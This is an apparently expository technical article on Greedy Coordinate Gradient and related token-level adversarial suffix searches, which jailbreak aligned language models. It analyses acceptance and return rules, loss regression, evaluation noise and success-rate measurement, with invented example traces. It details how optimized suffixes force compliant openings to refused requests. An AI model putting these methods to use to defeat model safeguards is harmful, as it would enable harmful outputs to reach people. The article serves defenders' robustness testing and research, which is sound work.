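# Acceptance rules and loss regression in token-level adversarial prompt search

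## How token-level prompt search works

Token-level prompt search is a family of automated methods that change a language model's output by altering its prompt a few tokens at a time. A token is the unit of text a model processes, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The search keeps the user's request fixed and changes a short sequence of extra tokens, called the suffix, that usually follows it. The attacker chooses a target, the token sequence that the model's answer should begin with, and looks for a suffix that makes the target likely. The resulting suffixes mostly look like gibberish.

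In most published attacks, the target is the opening of a compliant reply to a request that the model would normally refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method for this purpose, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The search does not depend on harmful content. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ran GCG with the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles as targets.

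GCG needs white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how an output responds to small changes in the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the responses. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI coding agents design new attack algorithms, counts more than thirty methods derived from GCG and also uses white-box access.

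Defenders run such attacks on their own models because a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) changed only the objective that GCG optimizes, and GCG's success rate against a defended Llama 3 model rose from 2% to 50%. Researchers still have to choose how strong an attack to use when they test defences. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) measures robustness with ten rounds of GCG, while the original GCG experiments ran 500.

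### The token-forcing loss

Write $s$ for the suffix, $t = (t_1, \dots, t_T)$ for the target, and $c(s)$ for everything the model reads before it answers: system prompt, chat formatting, request and suffix. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid c(s)) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid c(s), t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

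Each term is the penalty for one target token, given the target tokens before it. Suppose the target is the harmless opening "The sky is", and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The whole target then has probability 0.324, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is about 1.13. The loss would be zero if the model gave the whole target a probability of 1. Some papers divide the loss by the number of target tokens, as Cherepanova and Zou do, which would turn 1.13 into 0.38. This never changes which of two suffixes has the lower loss for a given target, but it often makes loss values from different papers impossible to compare directly.

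If the undivided loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the whole target has a probability above one half, so every token in it does too. Each target token is then the most likely token at its position, and a model that always outputs the most likely next token will reproduce the target exactly. Above log 2, this is not guaranteed. In the example, another first token could have a probability of up to 0.6, and the model would output that token instead.

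### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful, so readers need to know the judge to interpret an ASR figure. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and any answer that contains none of them counts as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, gives a list of 29 strings that includes "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A compliant answer that uses the word "illegal" therefore counts as a refusal, while a page of nonsense counts as a success if it contains none of the strings. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also use phrase matching in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. They call it imperfect but find that it works fairly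 well in practice.

The other common judge is a second language model, which reads the answer and scores how harmful it is. A judge model can mark an attack as failed when the answer opens with the target but then turns harmless. Geisler and colleagues show a case on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B in which GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model still finished the answer harmlessly. An attack can therefore reach a low loss and still fail. Judge models also make mistakes, and two papers with different judges can report different ASRs for the same answers.

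When the targets are harmless, a researcher can check whether the model's output contains the target word for word instead of using a judge. By that measure, Cherepanova and Zou succeeded with 66% of their Wikipedia sentences on Vicuna-7B and 40% on LLaMA2-7B, both open chat models from 2023. Across all their datasets, LLaMA2-7B reproduced 71% of targets of up to ten tokens but under 10% of those longer than 22. Optimizers have improved a good deal since then. In *Claudini*, the targets are random ten-token sequences, which have no meaning for a method to exploit. The Claude agent's best algorithm reached an average loss of 0.26 on targets not used during development, compared with 2.45 for the strongest earlier method after tuning.

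### The size of the search

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take $32{,}000^{20}$ forms, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to list. The search is combinatorial because the best token at one position depends on the tokens at the others, so the positions cannot be optimized independently. Even finding the best single-token change to a given suffix by trial would take about 640,000 runs of the model.

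The technique for avoiding that computation predates GCG. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) attacked text classifiers by changing single characters, using one gradient computation to estimate the effect of every possible change instead of running the model on each. Including the resulting examples in training cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) applied the same kind of estimate to prompts, to find out what a model has learned. It picks one position, takes the $k$ tokens with the best estimates there, and runs the model on each to find which actually performs best.

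Unlike AutoPrompt, GCG considers all positions in each round, which Zou and colleagues call a "seemingly minor change". In their 2023 experiments, with the same number of candidates per round, GCG made Vicuna-7B produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

### One step of GCG

At each step, the algorithm writes each token in the current suffix as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the token's embedding, its internal numerical representation of the token. This multiplication is smooth, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, including the zeros. One forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give a number for every vocabulary token at every suffix position. If $g_{i,b}$ is the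 number for token $b$ at position $i$, replacing token $a$ with $b$ at that position changes the loss by an estimated $g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$.

At each position, the algorithm keeps the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient, which are those with the largest estimated drop in loss. It then builds a batch of $B$ candidates. Each candidate is a copy of the current suffix with the token at one random position replaced by a random token from that position's list. The algorithm runs the model on all $B$ candidates to get their exact losses, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new current suffix. This process repeats for a fixed number of steps.

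Zou and colleagues used 20 positions, 256 tokens per position and batches of 512 candidates. Each batch covers at most a tenth of the 5,120 eligible swaps, and less than a thousandth of all possible single swaps. Nearly all the compute goes to the exact evaluations, which take 512 forward passes, while the gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass. Zhao and colleagues reduced this compute by first using GPT-2, a much smaller model, to screen out unpromising candidates. This cut the time per step on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 9.2 seconds to 2.6.

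### Why the gradient is not enough

The gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in the input, but swapping a token can be a large change, so the gradient can rank replacements wrongly. For example, let each token's embedding be a single number $e$, and let the loss be $(e-1)^2$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The possible replacements are token B at 1 and token C at 4. Multiplying slope by distance estimates a change in loss of −2 for B and −8 for C, so the gradient ranks C first. Only an exact evaluation shows that the loss would fall to 0 with B and rise to 9 with C.

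Two papers describe this failure in real attacks. *GlitchMiner* (2024) traces inaccurate estimates to tokens too far from the current one for a first-order approximation to hold. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that GCG's ranking combines how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how far it moves, so a long move in a mediocre direction can outrank a short one in a good direction. Token C is a one-dimensional example of this problem.

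In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how noisy GCG's token ranking is on the harmless task of finding prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. They drew candidates from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens and noted the rank of each one that improved on the current prompt. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, though the large improvements clustered near the top. When they drew from the whole vocabulary instead, more of the improvements came from better-ranked tokens. The ranking gives some information, but far too little to rely on without checking the candidates. Their objective was a feature activation, not a token-forcing loss, and the degree of noise may well differ between the two.

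In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced GCG's gradient with a linear prediction of it that takes less compute, and kept the exact evaluation. ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests, barely changed. It was 50.9% with the predicted gradient and 49.4% with the true one on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama-2-7B. The confidence intervals extend to about five points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. GCG apparently works with a rough ranking of candidates as long as exact losses determine which one it picks. The experiment does not show how rough the ranking could get, because the random baseline inserted a random suffix and did no selection. A fairer test of the gradient's value would have kept the exact evaluation and drawn the candidates at random.

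### Proposal, acceptance and return

Ciosek and colleagues could make that swap because this kind of search has separable parts. The proposal rule determines how the search generates candidate suffixes from the current one. In GCG, it covers the gradient, the top-$k$ lists and the random draw of $B$ single-token substitutions. The acceptance rule determines which suffix the search continues from. GCG computes the exact loss of each candidate in the batch and moves to the one with the lowest, regardless of the current suffix's loss. The return rule determines which suffix the search outputs when it stops.

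Suppose the random draw in the toy case produces a batch that contains only token C. GCG moves to it, and the loss rises from 1 to 9. Nothing in the algorithm prevents such a step, though how often one occurs on a real model is an empirical question. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses a version that also takes its proposals from the gradient and tries single swaps, but keeps the current prompt when no candidate improves the objective. In the toy case, that version would keep the current token, with its loss of 1, and try again. The paper also calls this version GCG, so readers can't tell from an attack's name alone which acceptance rule it used.

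Return rules also vary without much notice. The published GCG algorithm returns the current suffix after the last step. In the same paper's experiments on transferring suffixes to other models, Zou and colleagues instead used the prompt with the lowest loss from each run. AutoPrompt has an explicit return rule. Shin and colleagues scored the prompt on separate development data after every round and returned the best one from the entire search. The return rule matters whenever the acceptance rule lets the loss rise. If the toy search stopped right after its move to C, the published GCG rule would return a suffix with a loss of 9, while a rule that returned the best suffix seen so far would return the one with a loss of 1.

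## What loss regression is and how to measure it

When the toy search moved to token C, its loss rose from 1 to 9. That is a loss regression: a step after which the current suffix has a higher loss than before, on the same objective. Write $s_t$ for the current suffix after step $t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for one fixed loss function, with the same model, requests and targets throughout the run. Step $t$ regresses if

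$$\mathcal{L}(s_t) > \mathcal{L}(s_{t-1})$$

Loss regression occurs only when the search moves to a suffix with a higher loss than the current one. A batch of 512 candidates may contain hundreds of worse suffixes, but these don't count as regressions unless the search adopts one.

Logging regressions in GCG takes almost no extra computation, because the gradient pass at the start of each step already computes the current suffix's loss. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely used implementation, returns the loss and suffix from every step, along with the best suffix of the run.

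### Rises with other causes

A logged loss can also rise for reasons unrelated to the acceptance rule, most often because the objective changes during the run. In the universal version of GCG, Zou and colleagues optimize one suffix for many requests, starting with one request and adding the next once the suffix works on all the current ones. The objective is the sum of the losses, and no loss is below zero, so adding a request can never lower the total. If a suffix has losses of 0.5 and 0.6 on two requests and 2.0 on a third, adding the third raises the logged loss from 1.1 to 3.1, although the suffix has not changed.

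The attack in Zhang and Wei (2024), *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, changes its objective at every step because it cycles through the training requests and scores each batch on just one. Neighbouring values in its log therefore belong to different requests. Geisler and colleagues use an objective that depends on new answers the model generates during the run. They warn that its value does not consistently measure progress across steps, and they use a modified version to choose which suffix to return. In all these cases, a fair test for regression scores the old and new suffixes on the same requests and answers.

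Another cause is evaluation noise, where the same suffix gets a different loss when evaluated again. On a GPU, rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic can change with the batch size and with padding, the filler tokens that bring sequences in a batch to equal length. Geisler and colleagues noticed small padding effects in their judge's scores and padded every answer to the same length to remove them. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, reports a much larger effect on generated text. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token answer in a batch as on its own in only 19% of cases with a standard generation function, and in 71% with the toolbox's own function.

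Those figures probably overstate the noise in a token-forcing loss, because the loss uses a fixed target, whereas in generated text one changed token alters everything after it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls GPU randomness "usually negligible" and reports that ASR shifts by at most one to three percentage points for some models that evaluators do not run locally. Neither source measures the noise in the loss itself, but a researcher can do so by evaluating one suffix repeatedly at the batch sizes the attack uses. The same check works for an API whose log-probabilities vary between identical calls. A rise in loss no larger than the spread of these repeated measurements is weak evidence of regression.

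Running the whole attack at a lower precision changes the model and therefore the objective, so losses from the two versions do not belong in one trace. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 requests and got an ASR of 77% with 16-bit numbers and 71% with 8-bit ones. With so few requests, the difference could be due to chance.

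The third look-alike comes from tokenization. The search edits a list of token numbers, but the user of a hosted model can only type text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens again. If the list contains "sun" followed by "flower" and the tokenizer has a single token for "sunflower", the typed text gives the model a different input, with a different loss. If that loss is higher, it looks like a regression between the end of the search and the test, even if no step regressed.

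Most implementations discard candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back. Checking only the suffix can miss some changes, because its first token can merge with the end of the request, or its last token with the chat formatting. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. Over 3,000 GCG runs, this removed 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG's filter. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs.

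### Three measures of regression

Write $L_t$ for $\mathcal{L}(s_t)$, with $L_0$ the loss of the starting suffix, and $m_t$ for the best-seen loss after step $t$. Under GCG's rule the best candidate in every batch becomes the current suffix, so $m_t$ is simply the lowest of $L_0, \dots, L_t$. For a run of $T$ steps:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : L_t > L_{t-1}\}$$

$$\text{largest rise} = \max_t\,(L_t - m_t)$$

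$$\text{final gap} = L_T - m_T$$

The following eight-step trace is invented.

| Step | Loss | Best-seen loss | Rise above best-seen | Regresses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.20 | yes |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes |
| 7 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | yes |
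| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | no |

Steps 3, 6 and 7 regress, so the frequency is 3/8, or 37.5%. The largest rise above the best-seen loss is 0.50, at step 7, which accumulated over the two regressions at steps 6 and 7. The final gap is 0.20, even though the last step lowered the loss.

The three measures can rank the same searches differently. If the loss often rises slightly but soon recovers, the frequency is high and the largest rise is small. A search whose loss rises sharply once and then ends back at its lowest value has a low frequency and a final gap of zero, but its largest rise is large. A paper that reports only the final loss gives none of these measures.

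### What the return rule changes

If the search in the table returns its last suffix, the attacker gets a loss of 0.80. If it returns the best-seen suffix, from step 5, the loss is 0.60 and the final gap is zero. The search visits the same suffixes in the same order either way, so the frequency stays at 37.5% and the largest rise at 0.50. Returning the best-seen suffix only requires storing one extra suffix and its loss.

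In this example, the return rule affects the outcome as well as the reported loss. A loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees the target when the model always picks the likeliest token, and 0.60 is below this threshold while 0.80 is above it. The return rule cannot recover the steps that the search spent at higher losses after step 5. The acceptance rule determines whether the search continues from the better suffix, which might have led to a lower loss, such as 0.40. Anyone splitting a reported gain into parts has to separate the effects of the two rules.

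*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) plots several GCG-based attacks that end on a less effective suffix than one they found earlier in the search. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) store the step with the lowest loss because it need not be the last. Their results allow a rough estimate of how often it isn't. They count each success as 1 minus a penalty of 0.2 times the square of the fraction of the step budget used, and for GCG they take the lowest-loss step as the number of steps used. If the lowest loss had always come at the end of the 250-step run, the penalty would have cut the score by about a fifth. It cut the score by 16% on Vicuna-7B, from 54% to 45.3%, and by about 15% on two other models. The lowest loss must therefore have come before the last step in at least about a fifth of the successful runs. These figures don't show how far the final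 loss was above the lowest.

### Success at the last, best-seen or any step

An attack on one request can count as successful in three ways. Last-step success means the answer to the final suffix passes the judge. Best-loss success means the answer to the best-seen suffix passes. Any-step success, which Beyer and colleagues call "many-trial", means the answer to the current suffix passes at one or more steps.

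If the model in the invented run produces the target only at step 5, last-step success is 0, while best-loss and any-step success are both 1. When every current suffix is tested, any-step success is never lower than the other two. Either last-step or best-loss success can be the higher of the two, because a suffix with a lower loss can still fail the judge.

*AdversariaLLM* reports that most testing frameworks evaluate only the final suffix or the one that scores best on a proxy such as the loss. It evaluates every step instead. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) uses the last suffix for its GCG baseline when a run has not converged after 1,000 iterations. This gave an ASR of 83.84%, compared with 54.26% for the suffix at iteration 500, but these figures do not show whether a suffix from an iteration in between would have done better.

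Later regression does not affect the result of an attack that tests every current suffix and stops at the first success. In the example, the attack stops at step 5, and that success would still count if it continued. Regression before the first success can still do harm. The rise in loss at step 3 may have delayed success until step 5, and that delay could have made a run limited to four steps fail. Menon and Cheng formally define an attack as ending at its first success or when the budget runs out, but GCG always used all 250 steps in their experiments, so their GCG results measure best-loss success.

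Testing every step adds relatively little compute when the researcher runs the model. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one optimization step can take up to a hundred times as much compute as generating one 256-token answer. Testing every step is less attractive against a deployed system because, as Menon and Cheng argue, each extra call gives the operator another chance to detect the attack through monitoring.

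Each extra test adds another chance of a judging error, so Beyer and colleagues want many-trial results reported separately and corrected for false positives. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 92% chance of at least one apparent success in 250 tests. But neighbouring suffixes often get similar answers, so the errors are correlated and the actual chance is lower.

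Picking a single step for all requests creates a related problem. Zhang and Wei report that universal suffixes from GCG had an average ASR of 38.1% on Vicuna-7B, but a maximum of 72.7% over all steps, and they used the test requests to find that maximum. Some of the difference is real, because an attacker can use a suffix from any step, but some is luck in the choice of step. Choosing the step on separate development requests, as AutoPrompt does, would remove the luck.

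### Selection bias under noise

The same kind of luck affects every step of a search whose loss evaluations are noisy. Suppose all $B$ candidates in a batch have the same true loss $\mu$, and each evaluation adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The search picks the lowest observed loss, and the expected value of that observation is

$$\mu - a_B\,\sigma, \qquad a_B = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,B\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{B-1}\,dz$$

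where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The factor $a_B$ is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 512. With a noise level of 0.05, the winner of a 512-candidate batch would look about 0.15 better than it is, although all the candidates are equally good.

Real candidates differ in their true losses. If those losses are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner's observed loss is too low by $a_B\,\sigma^2/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ on average. For 512 candidates, the bias is about $3\sigma$ when all true losses are equal and just under $\sigma$ when $\tau = 3\sigma$. The bias is therefore worst late in a run, when few candidates differ much from one another.

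This bias distorts all three measures. If a search has stalled, with every candidate equally good, and the log records the lowest observed loss of each batch, about half of the steps will look like regressions, because each value is as likely to be above the last one as below it. The best-seen loss also keeps falling. After 500 batches of 512, it is the lowest of 256,000 evaluations and is about 4.6 standard deviations below the true loss, while the lowest loss in the last batch is about three below. The log therefore shows an apparent final gap of about 1.5 standard deviations when the true gap is zero.

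Evaluating the selected candidate again, with fresh noise, gives an unbiased estimate of its loss. In GCG, the next gradient pass already does this, so a log built from the gradient passes avoids the bias that affects a log of batch minima. The logged values are still noisy, and picking the lowest of 500 brings back a smaller bias, so the suffix that the attack returns needs one more evaluation that was not used to choose it. Re-evaluation also cannot recover a slightly better candidate that was rejected because noise raised its measured loss. Averaging four evaluations of every candidate would halve the noise but take four times the computation. None of this helps if the error is a fixed effect of the batch layout, because repeating the same computation repeats the same error.

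### Whether a search should re-evaluate

Research on evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by random mutation and selection, has examined whether re-evaluation helps the search itself. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes single evaluation, where the algorithm keeps a solution's first score, from re-evaluation, where it scores the solution again at every comparison. Theorists have mostly assumed re-evaluation. For instance, *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018) re-evaluates parents in every iteration. One of its algorithms generates a batch of mutated copies and moves to the best one only if it is at least as good as the parent. This is an elitist counterpart of GCG's rule.

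Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved that re-evaluation can greatly slow a search. They studied an elitist algorithm that makes one mutated copy at a time. The task, LeadingOnes, scores a string of $n$ bits by the number of ones before the first zero, so 1101 scores 2. Noise flips a random bit just before scoring with probability $q$. If the algorithm keeps old scores and flips one bit per mutation, it finds the optimum in at most about $(1+q)n^2/(1-q)^2$ steps on average, which is $6n^2$ when noise affects half of all evaluations. Earlier work had shown that with re-evaluation, the running time grows faster than any polynomial once the noise rate exceeds the order of $\log n/n^2$.

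An algorithm that rescores the parent at every comparison risks losing a good parent each time. One flip near the start of the parent's string can cut its score to almost nothing, and a much worse copy then replaces it. An algorithm that keeps the old score runs that risk only once per solution. If the score it keeps is too high, the error does little lasting damage, because the algorithm soon finds a solution that really is that good.

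This probably does not carry over to prompt search. In LeadingOnes, noise can raise a score only by flipping the first zero, which happens with probability at most $q/n$, so undeserved high scores are rare. In a batch of 512 noisy losses, however, the lowest is almost always below that candidate's true loss. An elitist search that stored this value could reject real improvements for a long time, especially near the end of a run, when there is little left to gain. The batch-minimum rule avoids this problem because it never compares the batch with the current suffix.

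### Variation between seeds

Even with exact losses, two runs of the same attack can end differently, because GCG draws its candidates at random using a generator initialized by a number called the seed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran one attack on an undefended model under three seeds and compared which requests each run broke. The correlation between the lists, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.62. Two sets of judgments of the same answers had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the variation came from the search rather than the judge.

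Overall ASR can be much steadier than the results on individual requests. In Zhang and Wei's single-request attacks on Vicuna-7B, GCG's ASR had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points over five seeds. For universal suffixes, it was 8.7 points for the average ASR and 15.4 for the maximum, though those runs also differed in their training requests. Xiao and colleagues ran three seeds per setting and mostly found standard deviations of a few points, but in one setting a partial version of their method transferred to Qwen2-7B with a mean ASR of 40.8% and a standard deviation of 30.9 points. One loss trace is therefore poor evidence about an acceptance rule, and the three measures need many runs on the same requests, with several seeds for each rule.

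The number of requests also limits precision. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes out of 150 give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%.

Differences in setup and implementation also change ASR, and it is easy to mistake their effects for chance. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published ASRs for GCG on Llama-2-7B from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests that the attack's randomness is the likely cause. But Zou and colleagues got the 88% with a universal suffix, scored on the same requests they had trained it on. When they optimized a separate suffix for each request, they got 56%. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a single whitespace token at the start of the target cut GCG's any-step ASR on the 7B Llama 2 chat model from 91% to 63%, a far larger effect than the seed had in Zhang and Wei's single-request runs.

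## Moving to the best candidate in the batch

GCG uses the batch-minimum rule. If $C_t$ is the batch that the algorithm generates from $s_{t-1}$, the next current suffix is

$$s_t = \arg\min_{c \in C_t} \mathcal{L}(c)$$

This rule does not use $\mathcal{L}(s_{t-1})$. The algorithm makes what Zou and colleagues call "the replacement with the smallest loss", so it makes a replacement at every step. Later variants often keep the rule but change the proposals. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAGIC, which edits several tokens at once and only at selected positions, but still moves to the best candidate in the batch and returns the last suffix.

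### How often the loss rises

Let $p$ be the chance that one randomly drawn candidate is no worse than the current suffix. A step regresses only if all $B$ candidates are worse. If the draws are independent, this has probability

$$P(\text{regression}) = (1-p)^B$$

In the original GCG setup, each candidate is equally likely to be any of the 5,120 eligible swaps, so $p$ is the share of those swaps that do not raise the loss.

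| $p$ | Swaps that are no worse, out of 5,120 | Regression with $B=64$ | Regression with $B=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 256 | 4% | almost never |
| 0.01 | 51 | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 94% | 60% |
| 0.0002 | 1 | 99% | 90% |

A regression is more likely than not when $p$ is below about $0.69/B$, which is one good swap in 740 for a batch of 512 and one in 93 for a batch of 64. If no eligible swap is good enough, $p$ is zero and the loss rises regardless of batch size.

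At the start of a run, the suffix is arbitrary and many swaps improve it. Good swaps become scarcer as the search uses them up, so regressions should start out rare and become common. Suppose $p$ falls by the same factor at every step, from 0.05 at the start of a 500-step run to 0.0005 at the end. With batches of 512, the formula predicts two or three regressions in the first half of the run and about 109 in the second. With batches of 64, it predicts about 92 and 221. In a real run, $p$ would fall less smoothly, because undoing the last swap after a regression is an improvement, which raises $p$.

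Better proposals also reduce regression. When $p$ is small, doubling it has almost the same effect as doubling the batch. At $B=512$, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.002 cuts the regression probability from 60% to 36%. MAGIC may work partly by raising $p$, which would make regression less frequent under the same acceptance rule. It edits only positions where the current token's gradient is positive. Its developers found that, over 1,000 steps of ordinary GCG, the winning candidate usually replaced such a token. Editing several tokens at once could lower $p$, since one harmful edit can spoil a candidate.

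The formula gives how often the loss rises but not by how much, which also depends on the batch size. Suppose the eligible swaps change the loss by normally distributed amounts with mean +0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so that about 0.6% of them lower it. The best of 512 candidates then lowers the loss by 0.11 on average, while the best of 64 raises it by 0.03. With the smaller batch, the loss drifts upwards until swaps that lower it are common enough to balance the rises.

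Published results agree with the predicted direction but don't isolate the cause. In a later version of *Faster-GCG*, a paper on making the attack more efficient, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps with batches of 64 and 512 candidates. The lowest loss in each run averaged 0.350 with 64 candidates and 0.247 with 512. But the larger batches used eight times as many evaluations, so they would probably have reached a lower loss even without any regressions. The figures also leave out any increase in loss after a run's lowest point.

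### Repeats and copies in the batch

The formula is exact if the algorithm draws each candidate independently given the current suffix. The published pseudocode does this, so a batch can contain repeats. A batch of 512 from 5,120 swaps contains about 487 different candidates on average, and $(1-p)^B$ already accounts for the repeats. With five good swaps in the pool, drawing without repeats would lower the regression probability slightly, from 61% to 59%. The difference grows with the share of the pool that the batch covers. With 5,120 independent draws, the batch would still miss a lone good swap 37% of the time, while drawing 5,120 without repeats would always include it.

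Filtering out candidates that tokenize differently has a larger effect, because some implementations do not replace the candidates they remove. The GCG attack in PandaGuard, a library of attacks and judges, draws 512 candidates, filters them, and evaluates the rest (*Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*). AdversariaLLM reports that nanoGCG's filter removes 54.7% of candidates on average. At that rate, about 232 of the 512 would remain, and for $p=0.01$ the regression probability would rise from 0.6% to about 10%, assuming that the filter removes good and bad candidates at the same rate.

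The top-$k$ list for a position can include the token that is already there, and neither the published pseudocode nor PandaGuard's code excludes it. Drawing that token produces an exact copy of the current suffix. If the batch contains such a copy and the losses are exact, the best candidate cannot be worse than the current suffix, so the step is elitist even without an explicit rule to keep the current suffix.

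A batch is more likely to contain a copy of the current prompt when more of the lists include their position's current token. If all 20 lists do, each candidate has a 1 in 256 chance of being a copy, and about 87% of batches of 512 contain at least one. This falls to 63% if only half the lists include the current token, and to 22% if all of them do but the batch size is 64. A token appears in its own position's list only if fewer than 256 other tokens have a more negative gradient, which the algorithm doesn't guarantee. Copies count as "no worse" in the definition of $p$, so an estimate of $p$ that counts only improvements will overstate regression.

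### Comma and plus selection

The batch-minimum rule has a long history in evolutionary computation, where the current solution is the parent and the candidates are its offspring. With one parent and $\lambda$ offspring, comma selection, written $(1,\lambda)$, always replaces the parent with the best offspring. Plus selection, written $(1+\lambda)$, replaces the parent only if the best offspring is at least as good, as defined in *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023). GCG uses comma selection with $\lambda = B$, and the elitist rule is plus selection.

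Most theorems about plus and comma selection concern strings of $n$ bits, with a score to maximize. The usual mutation flips each bit independently with probability $1/n$. It flips one bit on average, but with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, about $1/e$ or 37%, it flips none and produces an exact copy of the parent. When the batch contains such a copy, comma selection cannot move to a lower score.

The standard test problem, OneMax, scores a string by its number of ones. Take a string with a single zero left. Almost every offspring that is not a copy is worse, so a comma search loses ground roughly when the batch contains no copy. That has probability $(1-1/e)^\lambda$, which is the regression formula with $p = 1/e$. An offspring that corrects the last zero is rare, with a probability of about $1/(en)$, so the search can expect to finish only if losses are about as rare. The loss probability falls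 to $1/n$ when

$$\lambda = \log_{e/(e-1)} n \approx 2.18 \ln n$$

Rowe and Sudholt (2014), in *The choice of the offspring population size in the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm*, proved that this is the threshold. At or above it, the comma algorithm solves OneMax efficiently. If $\lambda$ is smaller by any constant factor, the algorithm is inefficient on every function with a unique optimum. For strings of 1,000 bits, the threshold is about 15 offspring. The threshold is twice as high on LeadingOnes, where one harmful flip can undo most of the progress.

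Jägersküpper and Storch (2007) compared the two strategies in *When the plus strategy performs better than the comma strategy* and concluded that only values of $\lambda$ logarithmic in $n$ are interesting. With fewer offspring, comma selection fails on every function with a unique optimum, and with more, the two algorithms behave almost identically. Doerr (2020), who reviews these results in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, calls the behaviour at large $\lambda$ pseudo-elitism, because the algorithm could lose its best solution but very rarely does. Any benefit from comma selection can only come from the narrow range in between, so the choice of $\lambda$ is delicate.

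### Cliffs, valleys and planted optima

The usual argument for comma selection is that it lets a search leave a local optimum, a solution better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Jägersküpper and Storch constructed a function, Cliff, on which this works. For 300 bits, the score equals the number of ones up to 199 ones, drops to 100 at 200 ones, and then climbs to 200 when all the bits are ones. A plus search at 199 ones rejects everything just past the drop, so it has to flip about a hundred bits correctly in one step. A comma search crosses the drop when all its offspring land beyond it, and can then climb to the top.

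On Cliff, plus selection needs at least $n^{n/4}$ evaluations with high probability, while comma selection with $\lambda \ge 5\ln n$ needs on the order of $e^{5\lambda}$. However, Doerr notes that even the best $\lambda$ the theorem allows gives a guarantee of only $O(n^{25})$. Cliff is also an unusually easy case, because many routes lead upwards from just past the drop.

Doerr also studied a harder function, Jump, where a valley of low scores surrounds the global optimum. A search that steps down into the valley and then climbs almost always returns to the same local optimum. He proved that comma selection is no faster than plus selection on Jump for all reasonable parameter settings, apart from lower-order terms. The result holds for algorithms with one or several parents. Doerr suspects that hard practical problems look more like Jump than Cliff, but he leaves that judgement to the reader.

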